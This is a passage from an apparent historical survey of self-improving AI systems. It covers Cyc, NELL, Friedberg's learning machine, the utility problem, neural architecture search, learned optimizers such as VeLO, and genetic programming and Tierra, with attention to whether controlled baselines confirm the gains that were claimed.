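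Much of what Cyc needed was too obvious for an encyclopedia to print. Lenat and colleagues discuss a pair of sentences suggested by John McCarthy: Napoleon died on St. Helena, and Wellington was saddened. A reader has to infer that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard of his death. This inference relies on more general facts, such as that people react only to events they are aware of, and that news about famous people tends to reach their rivals.

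The plan for Cyc included a testable prediction. In autumn 1985, an average encyclopedia article required dozens of new common-sense frames. Lenat and colleagues guessed that after a few thousand articles this would settle at about one new frame for every ten articles. They estimated that entering a one-volume encyclopedia of 30,000 articles would take 150 person-years. They wrote that the project would need serious replanning if they weren't even close after roughly a decade.

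### What Lenat promised and what happened

By 1989 Cyc had about half a million entries. Lenat expected ten times as many by mid-1990 and about 50 million by the end of 1994. At roughly that point he expected a "crossover", after which it would be more cost-effective for Cyc to learn mostly on its own and from online texts. He jokingly gave the date as September 1, 1994. He also reported, without giving measurements, that each new fact was taking less and less work to enter. In their midterm report, *CYC*, Lenat and Guha (1990) still argued that the project might conclude within five years.

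The crossover did not come. Yuxi Liu's archival history, *Cyc* (2025), traces how the forecast changed. In 1995 Cyc had about a million assertions (individual facts and rules), and Lenat expected it to start learning by reading and discovery within ten years. In 2001 it had 1.5 million, and he hoped internet volunteers would help bring it to 100 million by 2007. In 2016 he declared the project essentially done, saying that most of what remained to be added was specialist knowledge.

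Liu puts the eventual total at about 30 million assertions, which took $200 million and 2,000 person-years. This count isn't strictly comparable with Lenat's early ones, because an entry in 1989 wasn't the same as a later assertion, and a rewrite around 1990 undid some of the work. Even so, Cyc had fewer assertions after nearly forty years than the number of entries Lenat had expected after ten.

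The cost of adding knowledge to Cyc is a better test of the theory than the amount added. Liu estimates that an assertion cost about $5 between 1990 and 2010 and about $0.70 after 2015. These figures are rough, since the project's totals work out at nearly $7 per assertion. People were still entering the assertions after 2015, though Cyc's existing knowledge might have started to help it acquire more. Liu gives two other possible reasons for the sevenfold fall: practice makes most kinds of production cheaper, and rules a business has already written down are easier to enter than common sense.

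### Why people never stopped entering facts

An early example from the project shows why Cyc had trouble learning by reading. The team wanted to record that grebes, a family of water birds, have small wings. Lenat and colleagues counted six things this could mean. The wings might, for instance, be short in absolute terms, short for an aquatic bird, or short compared with the grebe's other body parts. The team meant that grebes have smaller wings relative to their body size than other aquatic birds do. A program reading on its own would have to make choices like this constantly, and any mistakes would enter the knowledge base it used to interpret the next text.

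Lenat answered that more background knowledge would help the program choose. But reading was supposed to supply much of that knowledge, and nobody knew how much the program needed before it could read reliably. Cycorp, the company Lenat formed to continue the project, did work on the problem. Its publication list includes a 2009 paper, presented at a symposium on learning by reading, on how a system called TextLearner acquired rules. Lenat had predicted that reading would take over from people entering knowledge by hand, but this work did not lead to that.

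Cyc also lacked an evaluator that could replace its staff in judging whether new facts were true. It could check its entries for conflicts, gaps and duplicates, which helped people keep them consistent, but a false statement that contradicted no other entry would pass.

Reasoning with the facts required more human work. Cyc's language could express complicated statements, including ones about people's beliefs, but a general procedure for drawing conclusions from them was very slow. Engineers therefore wrote separate procedures for particular kinds of problem, and had more than a thousand by 2007. In 2010 they turned off the most general procedure because the system ran faster without it.

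Cyc had some success. Cycorp achieved long-term financial stability, which is unusual for a small technology company, and its publications include a 2010 paper on using Cyc to answer clinical researchers' questions. Some researchers still want a resource like Cyc. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) write in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* that the goal of a comprehensive, multi-purpose store of knowledge persists in AI.

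Cyc's design seems to have limited it more than a lack of resources did, because it required an exact logical translation of everything the program learned. Its 30 million facts may still have been too few for a fair test, since Lenat had estimated that a six-year-old knows about a billion things. But the project used about thirteen times the labour that the 1985 plan allowed for its encyclopedia, and more money would mainly have paid for more people to enter facts. Language models later learned a great deal of common sense from ordinary text, without anyone first entering it by hand. Cyc never really started improving itself, so we can learn little from it about why a working self-improvement loop stalls.

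### How NELL's extractors trained one another

NELL started with a list of categories, such as cities and sports, and relations, such as which athlete plays which sport. By 2015 the list had 280 categories and 327 relations, and people had supplied about a dozen examples of each. NELL also had 500 million web pages and could make up to 100,000 Google searches a day.

It had several extractors, programs that looked for new members of a category using different evidence. One used spelling, since a name ending in "burgh" is often a city. Another used the surrounding words, such as "mayor of". A third looked at the structure of web pages, for example whether a name appeared in a list with known cities, and a fourth used images. NELL ran them in a loop:

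1. Each extractor proposed beliefs, meaning statements such as "Pittsburgh is a city", with a level of confidence.
2. A program called the Knowledge Integrator compared the proposals and decided which beliefs to store and how much confidence to give them.
3. The stored beliefs became training examples for the extractors.
4. The retrained extractors went back to the web and proposed more.

If "Pittsburgh" appears both after "mayor of" and in a list of cities, two extractors agree and NELL stores it as a city. The spelling extractor can then learn from this example and propose other names ending in "burgh", even if they never appear near "mayor". Agreement works as an evaluator here because the extractors use different evidence, so a misleading spelling and a misleading list are unlikely to produce the same wrong answer by chance.

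NELL also used coupling constraints, rules that link the answer to one question with the answers to others. For instance, every beverage is a food, and nothing is both a beverage and a city, so high confidence that something is a city counts against classifying it as a beverage. Mitchell and colleagues report more than a million such constraints linking over 2,500 learning tasks. NELL added some of them itself by finding patterns in its stored beliefs and turning them into rules for inferring new beliefs.

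### Did NELL keep improving?

By November 2014 NELL had completed 886 iterations of its learning loop and had about 89 million beliefs, only 2 million of them held with high confidence. To test whether its reading had improved, Mitchell and colleagues recreated NELL as it had been at ten points in its history. They gave each version the same 500 million pages and access to the web as it stood on one day in November 2014, then checked about 11,000 of the resulting beliefs by hand, across 31 categories and relations. The latest versions did best. Among the ten most confident new predictions for each category or relation, 85% were correct.

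The improvement wasn't steady. The version from round 166 did better than those from rounds 261 to 731. Mitchell and colleagues think this was because people had corrected NELL unusually often just beforehand, when 31% of all the human feedback arrived within 67 rounds. The test excluded predictions that people had labelled, so the corrections seem to have improved NELL's reading more widely. The benefit was temporary, and NELL took hundreds more rounds to reach a similar level with less help.

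People made 85,088 corrections to NELL over 58 months, nearly all of them to point out false beliefs. Project members made most of these in the first two years, and visitors to NELL's website made many of the later ones. The researchers didn't report how long the corrections took, but at ten seconds each the total would be about 240 hours, very little compared with Cyc's 2,000 person-years. The researchers did no second run without corrections, so we can't tell how much NELL would have improved without them.

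Growth in NELL's high-confidence beliefs had slowed somewhat by 2014. NELL had found most country names within a few hundred rounds. Its methods relied on repeated mentions, so it found the common members of a category first. Under emotions, it began with words like "gladness" and "loneliness" and later added rarer ones like "cavilingness". Part of the slowdown therefore came from the task itself, because the easy facts had run out.

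NELL hadn't stalled completely, though. By July 2017 it had about 117 million beliefs, 3.8 million of them with high confidence. High-confidence beliefs had grown by about 57,000 a month since November 2014, up from 34,000 a month before. But in the meantime the system had gained more categories and relations, and its builders had added another extractor. NELL also counted a belief as high-confidence if several extractors proposed it independently, so a new extractor could raise the total even if the old ones hadn't improved.

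### How one wrong belief teaches others

Semantic drift is the gradual change in what a category means to a system as it learns from its own mistakes as if they were correct. NELL had a category for positions in a sports team, with correct members such as "quarterback" and "first base". It then began adding phrases ending in "layer", such as "defence layer" and "cloud layer", probably because "player" ends in the same letters.

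Once NELL stores "cloud layer" as a sports position, the phrase becomes a training example. It gives the spelling extractor more evidence that the ending "layer" marks a sports position. The extractor that uses surrounding words may learn that sports positions appear in weather reports and propose "cold front". Another extractor trained on the same bad examples may propose it too. Mitchell and colleagues report the mistake about "layer" and say that errors like it spread through NELL's self-training; "cold front" is a hypothetical next step. Language models trained on their own text can build up errors in a similar way.

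Coupling constraints prevented some of this drift. If NELL has already confidently classified "cloud layer" as weather, and nothing can be both weather and a sports position, the constraint corrects extractors that label it a sports position. Categories with suitable neighbours therefore tended to be more accurate. Accuracy was above 95% for rivers and body parts, even across the thousand most confident predictions, but well below 50% for authors in machine learning. Many of the errors there were computer scientists from other fields, for whom NELL had no category. Mitchell and colleagues thought that adding one for authors in human–computer interaction would help.

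NELL couldn't determine from its constraints when a category was full. There are only a few planets, but the program kept looking and proposed "counter earth" and "asteroid ida". The constraints also couldn't catch a mistake that was consistent with everything else NELL had stored. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that an autonomous learner can detect only whether its beliefs are consistent, not whether they are correct.

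The group did find conditions under which agreement reveals accuracy. Suppose two extractors answer a yes-or-no question with accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂, and make their errors independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is:

*p*₁₂ = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)

With three extractors there are three such equations and three unknown accuracies, which can be solved without checking any answers if every extractor does better than chance. For example, if the pairs agree 86%, 77% and 74% of the time, the accuracies must be 95%, 90% and 80%.

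Semantic drift undermines the independence assumption, because extractors trained on the same false belief can make the same mistake. The formula would then count their shared errors as evidence of accuracy. The researchers relaxed the assumption, treating independent errors as more likely rather than certain. Their estimates for 15 categories came within 0.01 of the true accuracies on average. This is promising, but by 2017 they still hadn't built such self-checking into NELL.

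### What limited NELL

NELL learned thousands of tasks from about a dozen examples each, and its reading became more accurate over several years. It also extended its own representation by proposing new relations between categories, such as which drug has which side effect. To find them, one component looked for pairs of categories that web pages often mentioned together and grouped the phrases connecting them. A person filtered the proposals, and each of the 62 relations added this way created new learning tasks.

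NELL could not change other parts of its design, such as its procedure for finding noun phrases, so any improvement that required changing them had to come from its builders. It also could not detect wasted effort, and it kept looking for countries after a year without finding a useful new one. Its builders decided when to introduce harder tasks. For the first six months, NELL only sorted names into categories and pairs of names into relations. The builders later added the search for rules and new relations.

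Computing power became a limit when the group tried to expand NELL much further. A newer tool produced 86,000 groups of verbs with similar meanings, each a possible relation, which was more than NELL's hardware and software could readily handle. The researchers also needed a way to decide which relations were worth learning, and they considered asking NELL's followers on Twitter.

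## Controlled tests of learned improvements against simple baselines, 1958 to 2023

Lenat reported no Traveller run without EURISKO's learned heuristics, and NELL's builders never ran it without human corrections, so we can't tell how much either system's own improvements contributed. Researchers in four other areas did test whether a system performed better with an improvement it had made for itself than without it, after accounting for the resources the improvement used. The baselines were simple, such as random guessing or a standard method with nothing learned, but they were surprisingly hard to beat.

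### Friedberg's learning machine

Richard Friedberg, a Harvard medical student, spent a summer at IBM working on a program that wrote other programs. On an IBM 704 he simulated a tiny computer called Herman, a "Teacher" that set problems and checked the answers, and a "Learner" that altered Herman's instructions. The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'* presented the work as evidence that computers could learn from experience. Friedberg was more cautious, saying that the machine had solved its problems, "but I am not satisfied by the way it came about". He thought he was as far from his final goal as the first person to notice that paper sticks to a comb was from discovering radio.

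A typical problem was to compute the AND of two stored bits, writing a 1 in a given place if both bits were 1 and a 0 otherwise. Herman ran programs of exactly 64 instructions, which the Learner initially chose at random. Each success raised the score of each instruction in its particular location, making it more likely to appear there in later programs. The Learner thus searched for a good instruction for each location, more or less independently of the others.

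The obvious baseline is to write a completely new random program at every attempt and remember nothing. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), Marvin Minsky reported that Friedberg's learning machine took about a thousand times longer than this baseline.

Friedberg and his colleagues blamed this partly on what Minsky called the "mesa phenomenon". Changing one instruction usually makes no difference to whether a program works, so the space of programs is mostly flat, like a tableland. A machine that takes small steps wanders across it without learning anything, while random guessing at least tries a different part of the space each time.

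In a second paper, *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) tried to improve the machine by changing how it generated and scored instructions, and sometimes by starting it with a few useful ones. It then did only a little worse than chance. They also ran versions without the scoring mechanism, which generally did worse, and concluded that grading individual instructions could help a machine learn.

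Minsky disagreed. He thought each change had only made the search more random and so brought the machine closer to guessing. He wanted to see at least some results that were better than chance before accepting that the learning worked. Both comparisons were sound. Scoring helped this machine, but the machine as a whole still did worse than having no learning at all.

Minsky's own explanation was credit assignment. Suppose one instruction jumps to location 40, where another instruction writes the correct answer. Both get credit when the program succeeds. If the Learner then replaces the instruction at location 40, the jump keeps its high score even though it may now ruin the program. The Learner had no way to credit the two instructions as a pair. Minsky argued that credit belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together, and that these groups form larger groups in turn. Genetic programming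 later evolved programs by exchanging whole pieces of code, which at least made it possible to pass on such groups intact.

Friedberg and colleagues had some success when they divided a problem into parts and made the machine solve them in order of difficulty. If one random program in a thousand solves the first part and one in a thousand solves the second, only about one in a million will solve both by luck, but a machine that can keep the first solution while it looks for the second needs about two thousand attempts. Minsky pointed out that Friedberg's demonstration didn't use the scoring mechanism. He concluded that a very general learning scheme would have to build on its earlier results and would also need a well-graded series of problems.

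Friedberg's machine also used a very awkward representation. Ren and colleagues say that searching through low-level code or raw network weights held back older self-improving systems in general, and that language models now make such searches much smaller.

### The utility problem: rules that cost more than they save

By the 1980s, programs could learn larger and more meaningful pieces of knowledge from their own problem solving. The learned rules were usually correct and reduced searching, but the program had to keep checking whether each rule applied.

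An early sign of this came from the Logic Theorist, a 1950s program that proved theorems in logic. Its builders added several heuristics to cut down its search, but Minsky noted that the work these saved was sometimes barely more than the work of running them, especially when the computer's memory was nearly full. None of the heuristics greatly improved the program's overall efficiency.

Steven Minton studied the problem systematically with PRODIGY, a planning program at Carnegie Mellon University. After working on a task, PRODIGY went back over its search, worked out why a choice had succeeded or failed, and turned the explanation into a general rule. When stacking blocks, for example, it might learn not to put a block on top of one that it still had to move. In *Quantitative Results Concerning the Utility of Explanation-Based Learning* (1988), Minton measured the value of a rule as follows:

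utility = (average saving when the rule applies × how often it applies) − average cost of checking it

Suppose a planner takes 10 milliseconds per decision and needs 2,200 decisions to solve a problem, or 22 seconds. It then learns ten rules. Each rule takes 2 milliseconds to check at every decision, applies once in 50 decisions, and saves 60 milliseconds of searching when it applies. The utility of each rule is 60/50 − 2 = −0.8 milliseconds per decision.

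The ten rules each apply 20 times and save six decisions each time, which cuts the planner's decisions from 2,200 to 1,000. Those 1,000 decisions take 10 seconds, but checking all ten rules at each one takes another 20. The planner therefore needs 30 seconds for a problem that took 22 without the rules. Anyone who measured only the amount of searching would conclude that learning had worked very well.

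Soar, a program intended as a general architecture for intelligence, had the same problem in a more extreme form. When Soar's rules didn't determine its next step, it created a subproblem and searched for a solution. It then stored the result as a new rule, called a chunk, to avoid repeating the search. *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and Its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness* (Milind Tambe, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom, 1990) found that chunking reduced the number of steps Soar took but sometimes greatly increased its total running time.

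Some chunks were slow to check because their conditions could be partly satisfied in a huge number of ways. For example, a rule might recognise a route of a given length between two points on a grid. Each point has up to four neighbours, so checking the rule can involve as many as 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 partial routes for four steps, and more than 65,000 for eight. Checking the rule can therefore amount to repeating the search it was supposed to replace.

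Researchers found several ways to reduce the problem:

- **Discarding bad rules.** PRODIGY estimated the utility of each new rule and kept track of its costs and benefits in later use. It threw out rules whose utility was negative. With this safeguard, learning made PRODIGY faster overall in all three of Minton's test domains.
- **Restricting what rules can express.** Tambe and colleagues limited the form in which Soar recorded its knowledge, so that no chunk could become very expensive to check. The chunks were then less general, and Soar needed more of them.
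- **Checking rules faster.** Robert Doorenbos (1995), in *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems*, improved the procedure that Soar used to find applicable rules. If a rule needs both a red block and an open box, and there are no open boxes, the new procedure ignores red blocks for that rule until an open box turns up.

Doorenbos tested his procedure on seven systems that each learned at least 100,000 rules, and it greatly reduced or eliminated the slowdown in all of them. In the example above, cutting the time per check from 2 milliseconds to half a millisecond would reduce the total time from 30 seconds to 15, so the same ten rules would become worth having. But the procedure addressed the slowdown from having very many rules, and a single rule that took a long time to check could still slow a system down.

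These replies show that the utility problem was not a fundamental barrier to learning, but a system had to manage its knowledge better as it acquired more. In Doorenbos's case, a person made that improvement.

PRODIGY did worse in a second comparison, against Oren Etzioni's program STATIC, which derived rules by analysing a domain's definition without solving any practice problems. In *Acquiring Search-Control Knowledge via Static Analysis* (1993), he reported that STATIC's rules were up to three times as effective as PRODIGY's on PRODIGY's own test domains, and were produced 26 to 77 times faster. PRODIGY had outperformed the planner running without rules, but it hadn't needed to learn from experience to do that in these domains.

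### Neural architecture search and random search

A neural network's architecture is the arrangement of its layers and the connections between them. People normally design the architecture, and training then sets the weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes. Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google tried to automate that design work in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

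One network, the controller, wrote descriptions of other networks. The system trained each proposed network on a task, tested it on data held back from training, and then adjusted the controller to make designs like the successful ones more likely. On CIFAR-10, a standard test of recognising small images, the best design had an error rate of 3.65%, which rivalled the best networks designed by people.

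The controller tried 12,800 designs for this result, with up to 800 graphics processors (GPUs) running at once. A later paper from the same group put the search at 28 days, so it could have used up to 22,400 GPU-days, or about 61 years on a single processor. Zoph and Le did compare their method with random search on a language task, and the controller found better designs.

Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar (2019) made a tougher comparison in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*. By then, researchers had greatly reduced the computation needed for architecture search by sharing weights. They trained one large network that contained all the candidate designs instead of training each one from scratch. Li and Talwalkar kept this shortcut but removed the controller and picked designs at random. They scored these designs with the shared weights and fully trained the most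 promising.

Random search with shared weights achieved the best result of any architecture search to that point on a standard language benchmark, and a highly competitive one on CIFAR-10. Even a simpler version, which trained random designs separately and stopped training the bad ones early, did at least as well as ENAS, a leading search method, on both benchmarks.

Random search did so well because people had already done most of the design work by choosing the building blocks and the ways of combining them. Nearly every combination worked quite well. *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard* (Yang et al., 2020) confirmed this by comparing eight search methods, on five image datasets, with the average of randomly chosen designs from the same space. Many of the methods struggled to do significantly better. The details of the final training run often affected the results more than the choice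 of design.

Later searches produced some clearer gains. *Primer* (So et al., 2021) looked for improvements to the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Its search combined lower-level operations, so it depended less on ready-made parts. At one size, the resulting model matched the quality of a standard one with about a quarter of the computing. Most of the benefit came from two simple changes that anyone could add to an existing model. In more recent systems, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, language models propose the changes instead of a specially trained controller.

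### Learned optimizers and the attempt to train their successors

An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a network's weights during training. The simplest one works out the gradient, which shows how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves each weight a small distance in the direction that reduces the error:

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − *α* *g*ₜ

Here *w* is the weights, *g* is the gradient, and *α* is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Adam, the usual choice for many years, also takes account of earlier gradients. A learned optimizer replaces the fixed rule with a small neural network *U*, which has weights *θ* of its own:

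*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − *U*(*g*ₜ; *θ*)

Researchers train the optimizer by using it on many practice tasks, measuring how well the resulting networks perform, and adjusting *θ* accordingly. A learned optimizer is itself a neural network, so researchers can use it to train the next learned optimizer and directly test recursive self-improvement.

Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues at Google (2020), in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, compared a learned optimizer with Adam. They trained the optimizer on about 6,000 tasks. Without any adjustment for the task at hand, it did about as well as Adam did after modest tuning. They then used it to train new copies of itself from scratch, and the copies improved at about the same rate as when Adam trained them.

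Metz and colleagues compared this to the first time a compiler is complete enough to compile itself. The result was impressive because training an optimizer was unlike anything in the practice tasks. But recursive self-improvement requires the learned optimizer to be better than Adam at this job, and it was only about equal. It also got worse if training continued beyond 10,000 steps, the length of its practice runs.

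The same group then made a much larger attempt. In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained an optimizer for about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 of Google's specialised AI chips (TPUs) around the world, using roughly 4,000 TPU-months in total. The practice tasks covered many kinds of network, including other learned optimizers.

VeLO needed no tuning on the 83 fairly small tasks used to test it. It was faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on every task, and more than four times faster on about half. On over 85% of the tasks, it also beat a stronger hand-designed optimizer tuned over 1,000 trials.

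VeLO did worse on tasks unlike those it was trained on. It fell behind on models with more than about 500 million weights and on runs of more than 200,000 steps. When it trained a language model with 8 billion weights, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned hand-designed optimizer.

An appendix to the paper describes using VeLO to train a copy of itself. The copy improved at first, but after about 500 steps the training became unstable and its performance collapsed. VeLO successfully trained an optimizer of the simpler 2020 design, which kept improving over three days. That optimizer matched tuned Adam on more than half of the test tasks, but the team couldn't get it to do better. They didn't have the resources to study these runs carefully, so we don't know whether other settings would have worked. The larger project had produced a better optimizer, but its design was also harder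 to train, and VeLO wasn't good enough to train it.

#### The 2023 re-evaluation

VeLO took an enormous amount of computing to train, but this could still have been worthwhile if enough people used it. The calculation is the same as for PRODIGY's rules, with the computing for training spent once at the start. If VeLO saved a quarter of the computing on each project, for example, people would have to use it on projects that would otherwise take 16,000 TPU-months before the savings equaled the computing used to train it.

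Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, tested whether such savings were realistic. On four larger tasks from a public benchmark, they compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers that used default settings. In one test they set a target for each task and measured how long each optimizer took to reach it. An optimizer that was fastest on every task would score 1.

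| Optimizer | Speed in reaching training targets | Speed in reaching validation targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| NAdamW (a variant of Adam) | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| VeLO | 0.19 | 0.71 |

The training targets measure performance on the examples the network learns from, which is what VeLO had been trained to improve. Adam reached all four within the time allowed, and VeLO reached one. VeLO did best on the validation targets, which use new examples. Rezk and colleagues suggest this was partly accidental. On some tasks, a network that fits its training examples too closely does worse on new ones, so an optimizer that fits the training examples more slowly can do better on the new ones.

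They also found that VeLO needs a setting, although its builders had claimed it needed none. The user has to specify in advance how many steps the training will take. On one task VeLO reached the training target only when they entered 75% of the true number, and on another only when they entered the full number.

Four tasks are too few to settle how good VeLO is in general, and the two evaluations gave conflicting results about where it is weak. In its builders' tests on this benchmark, VeLO lost to tuned Adam only on a task that involved predicting the properties of molecules. In the re-evaluation, that was the only task on which VeLO had the lowest training error. Still, 4,000 TPU-months of training should have produced a clear advantage, and VeLO didn't show one in the re-evaluation.

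#### Cheaper learned optimizers since VeLO

VeLO's builders had expected the compute needed to train a learned optimizer to fall by several orders of magnitude, as it had in architecture search, and it did. *Celo* (2025) describes a learned optimizer that took 24 GPU-hours to train. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) describes a successor that took 4.5 GPU-hours, around 650,000 times fewer chip-hours than VeLO, though the chips differ.

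Celo2 learned from four simple tasks with images of 8 by 8 pixels, yet it worked on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the networks it practiced on. It outperformed both VeLO and well-tuned AdamW, another common variant of Adam. This is partly because Celo2 learns only the update rule and leaves the user to tune the learning rate, whereas VeLO also had to determine the size of each step. Celo2 also borrows a mathematical operation from Muon, a hand-designed optimizer introduced in 2024, and uses AdamW to update some of the weights.

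Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, borrowed even more from Muon. Their version of Celo2 begins by imitating Muon's updates, then gradually shifts to learning from its own results. Training it took less than seven GPU-hours, and it beat Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon was better at 1.3 billion. Huang and colleagues note that hand-designed optimizers remain dominant in practice. The compute needed to train a learned optimizer is therefore no longer a serious objection to using one, but learned optimizers have yet to maintain their advantage over the best human designs at larger scales.

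### What the controls revealed

The demonstrations were mostly accurate about what they tested. Soar did take fewer steps, and VeLO was fast on its builders' 83 tasks. In three of the four areas, the builders had run a control, and their system had beaten it. Friedberg's group compared their machine with one that had no scoring, Zoph and Le compared their controller with random search, and VeLO's builders compared it with tuned Adam. Each line of work looked much weaker when other people chose the comparison, so a claim of self-improvement needs a baseline chosen by someone who would be happy to see the baseline win.

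Controlled tests also showed that people deserved some of the credit. Random search could find good networks because experts had filled the search space with them, and part of Celo2's performance comes from the work of Muon's designers. Researchers also keep improving the baselines. An optimizer that beat Adam in 2022 would have had to beat Muon two years later, so a system that improves itself more slowly than researchers improve its rivals will appear to fall behind.

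Most of these experiments tested only whether one round of learning was worth the resources it used. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that repeated optimization alone doesn't establish recursive improvement. Of these systems, only the learned optimizers were tested directly for recursion. The 2020 optimizer trained its successor about as well as Adam did, and VeLO failed to train a copy of itself.

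## Evolving programs: genetic programming and digital organisms

Friedberg's learning machine altered a single program one instruction at a time and did worse than guessing. Researchers later had much more success by keeping a population of programs and letting the better ones produce offspring. Genetic programming does this to solve a problem set by people. Digital organisms are programs that copy themselves inside a simulated world and compete for computing time. Researchers have run both for many thousands of generations, long enough for the discoveries to run out.

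### How genetic programming works

Suppose we want a formula that gives 2, 6 and 12 when *x* is 1, 2 and 3. The formula may use *x*, the number 1, addition, subtraction and multiplication.

1. The system writes a population of random formulas. Three of them are *x* + *x*, *x* × *x* and *x* + 1.
2. It scores each one by its total error over the three cases. These three have errors of 8, 6 and 11.
3. It picks parents, favouring low errors. Here it picks *x* + *x* and *x* × *x*.
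4. It replaces a random part of one parent with a random part of the other. If *x* × *x* replaces the second *x* in *x* + *x*, the child is *x* + (*x* × *x*), which has no error at all. The system may also change a part at random.
5. The children become the next generation, and the system goes back to step 2.

The example is unusually lucky. In real runs, most children are no better than their parents and many are worse. Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, traces the idea of evolving programs to Turing's comparison between evolution and the design of a child machine, although Turing did not imagine a population or anything like sexual reproduction.

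### What Koza's programme achieved

By 2010 John Koza had listed 76 results from genetic programming that he called human-competitive. A result qualified if it met any one of eight criteria, such as matching a patented invention. Genetic programming had reinvented an electrical filter from a 1917 patent, for example, and found rules for tuning industrial controllers that earned Koza and two colleagues a patent in 2005. Some of the criteria were loose enough that the list also includes a football-playing program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written ones.

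Koza's own group produced 28 of these results between 1987 and 2002, on five computers. It got none on the first computer and 12 on the last, which was 13,900 times as fast. The two patentable inventions came from a run of almost 29 days on that last computer. Koza saw the results progress steadily from toy problems to previously patented inventions to new inventions as computing power grew, and he expected this to continue.

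This was a real achievement, but the group's results improved largely because other people built faster computers. Each run started with random programs, so evolving a good filter did not make the system better at evolving the next one.

Faster computers also help less than one might expect, because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. In a language with 26 instructions, making a program one instruction longer multiplies the number of possible programs by 26, so a computer 13,900 times as fast could exhaustively search programs only about three instructions longer. Evolution can do far better than an exhaustive search, but only if programs that partly solve the problem score higher than those that don't solve it at all.

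### Programs that fill up with useless code

Genetic programming also tends to produce bloat, where programs keep growing without getting much better. For example, the formula *x* + (*x* × *x*) could become *x* + (*x* × *x*) + (*x* − *x*) × (anything). The added part always equals zero, so the "anything" can grow without changing the result.

Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, let this process continue for up to 100,000 generations. The programs had to compute a simple function of six bits, which has only 64 possible inputs. In one run with 500 programs, all 500 had a perfect score by generation 312. The programs kept growing until generation 5,355, when one reached the limit of a million instructions and the run ended. On average, only about 500 instructions in each program affected its answers. In other runs, with a higher limit, some programs grew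 to more than 100 million instructions.

Useless code spreads because it protects the useful part. A random cut hits useful code half the time in a program with 500 useful instructions out of 1,000, but only about once in 2,000 cuts if the program has a million instructions and the same 500 are useful. Larger programs therefore have fewer broken children. Langdon found that when two parents with perfect scores had a child with a worse score, the parent that supplied the main body of the child was smaller than average 90% of the time. Selection removed these children, and the average size rose.

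The same protection makes a beneficial change less likely, so bloat could cause a stall. But in Langdon's runs, bloat mostly came after the stall, since nearly all the populations had already solved the problem. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) supports this order of events, explaining that when a population finds no more improvements, selection may turn into a random search for new ways to write the best program it already has. Bloat then makes the stall harder to escape, because long programs take longer to run and most changes fall in dead code. The usual remedies keep programs manageable but don't supply the missing improvements. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) describes these remedies, which include capping program size and choosing the shorter of two equally good programs.

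The choice of task matters too. *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions* (2019) reports runs of up to a million generations on a problem with continuous values instead of 64 right-or-wrong answers. The programs kept evolving, and only the smaller populations converged on a single score.

### Evolving the evolutionary method

People normally write the rules for recombining programs and keep them fixed throughout a run. In a 1987 thesis, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed evolving the rules as well. Ren and colleagues describe his framework as one in which evolution could optimise both the candidate solutions and the learning procedures that generate them. A procedure for improving programs is itself a program, so in principle the system could also improve the procedure that improves procedures. The thesis is remembered more for this design than for its results.

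In the late 1990s, Bruce Edmonds tried a version he called meta-genetic programming. One population contained candidate solutions, and a second contained programs that recombined them. He tested it on the parity problem, deciding whether a string of bits has an even or an odd number of 1s. The method depended on giving the recombining programs a language that preserved variety among the solutions. Without that, a recombining program might do well for a while by copying the best solution, but soon there would be no different solutions left to combine.

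Evaluation also takes more computation at the second level. The system can score a solution by running it, but to score a recombining program it must use that program to produce many solutions and run them. Each further level multiplies the computation again. Success on one test problem also could not show whether better recombining programs would lead to still better ones, as recursive self-improvement requires.

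Even evolving a single setting can go wrong. In *A Simple Model of Unbounded Evolutionary Versatility as a Largest-Scale Trend*, the mutation rate also evolves. Most mutations are harmful, so a lower rate helps in the short run, and in the first experiment the rate fell steadily. If it had reached zero, long-term growth in fitness would have ended.

### Tierra: evolution without a score

The biologist Thomas Ray argued in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) that selecting programs by a score chosen in advance could never be as creative as natural selection. His simulated world, Tierra, had no score. It was a block of memory with room for 60,000 instructions, where programs copied themselves with occasional random errors. Each program received a share of processor time. When memory filled up, the system killed the oldest programs first, but programs that made errors were killed sooner.

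Ray wrote one ancestor, 80 instructions long, that could do nothing except copy itself. The following kinds evolved from it:

| Length in instructions | How it lived |
|---|---|
| 45 | A parasite with no copying code, which ran a neighbour's |
| 79 | A host that resisted the 45-instruction parasite |
| 51 | A parasite that got round this resistance |
| 80 | A hyper-parasite, which took over a parasite's processor time to copy itself |
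| 61 | A social form that could copy itself only next to similar programs |
| 27 | A cheater that sat between social programs and seized control |

The parasite could arise from a single mutation. The ancestor calculated its own length by searching for a marker at its end. A change to one instruction could create a copy of this marker halfway along, so the program calculated its length as 45 instructions and copied only those, leaving out the copying code.

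Programs also became more efficient. The University of Delaware's magazine, Messenger, reported in 1992 that the shortest one had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor. Programs can't get much shorter than that, because a program needs a minimum number of instructions to copy itself.

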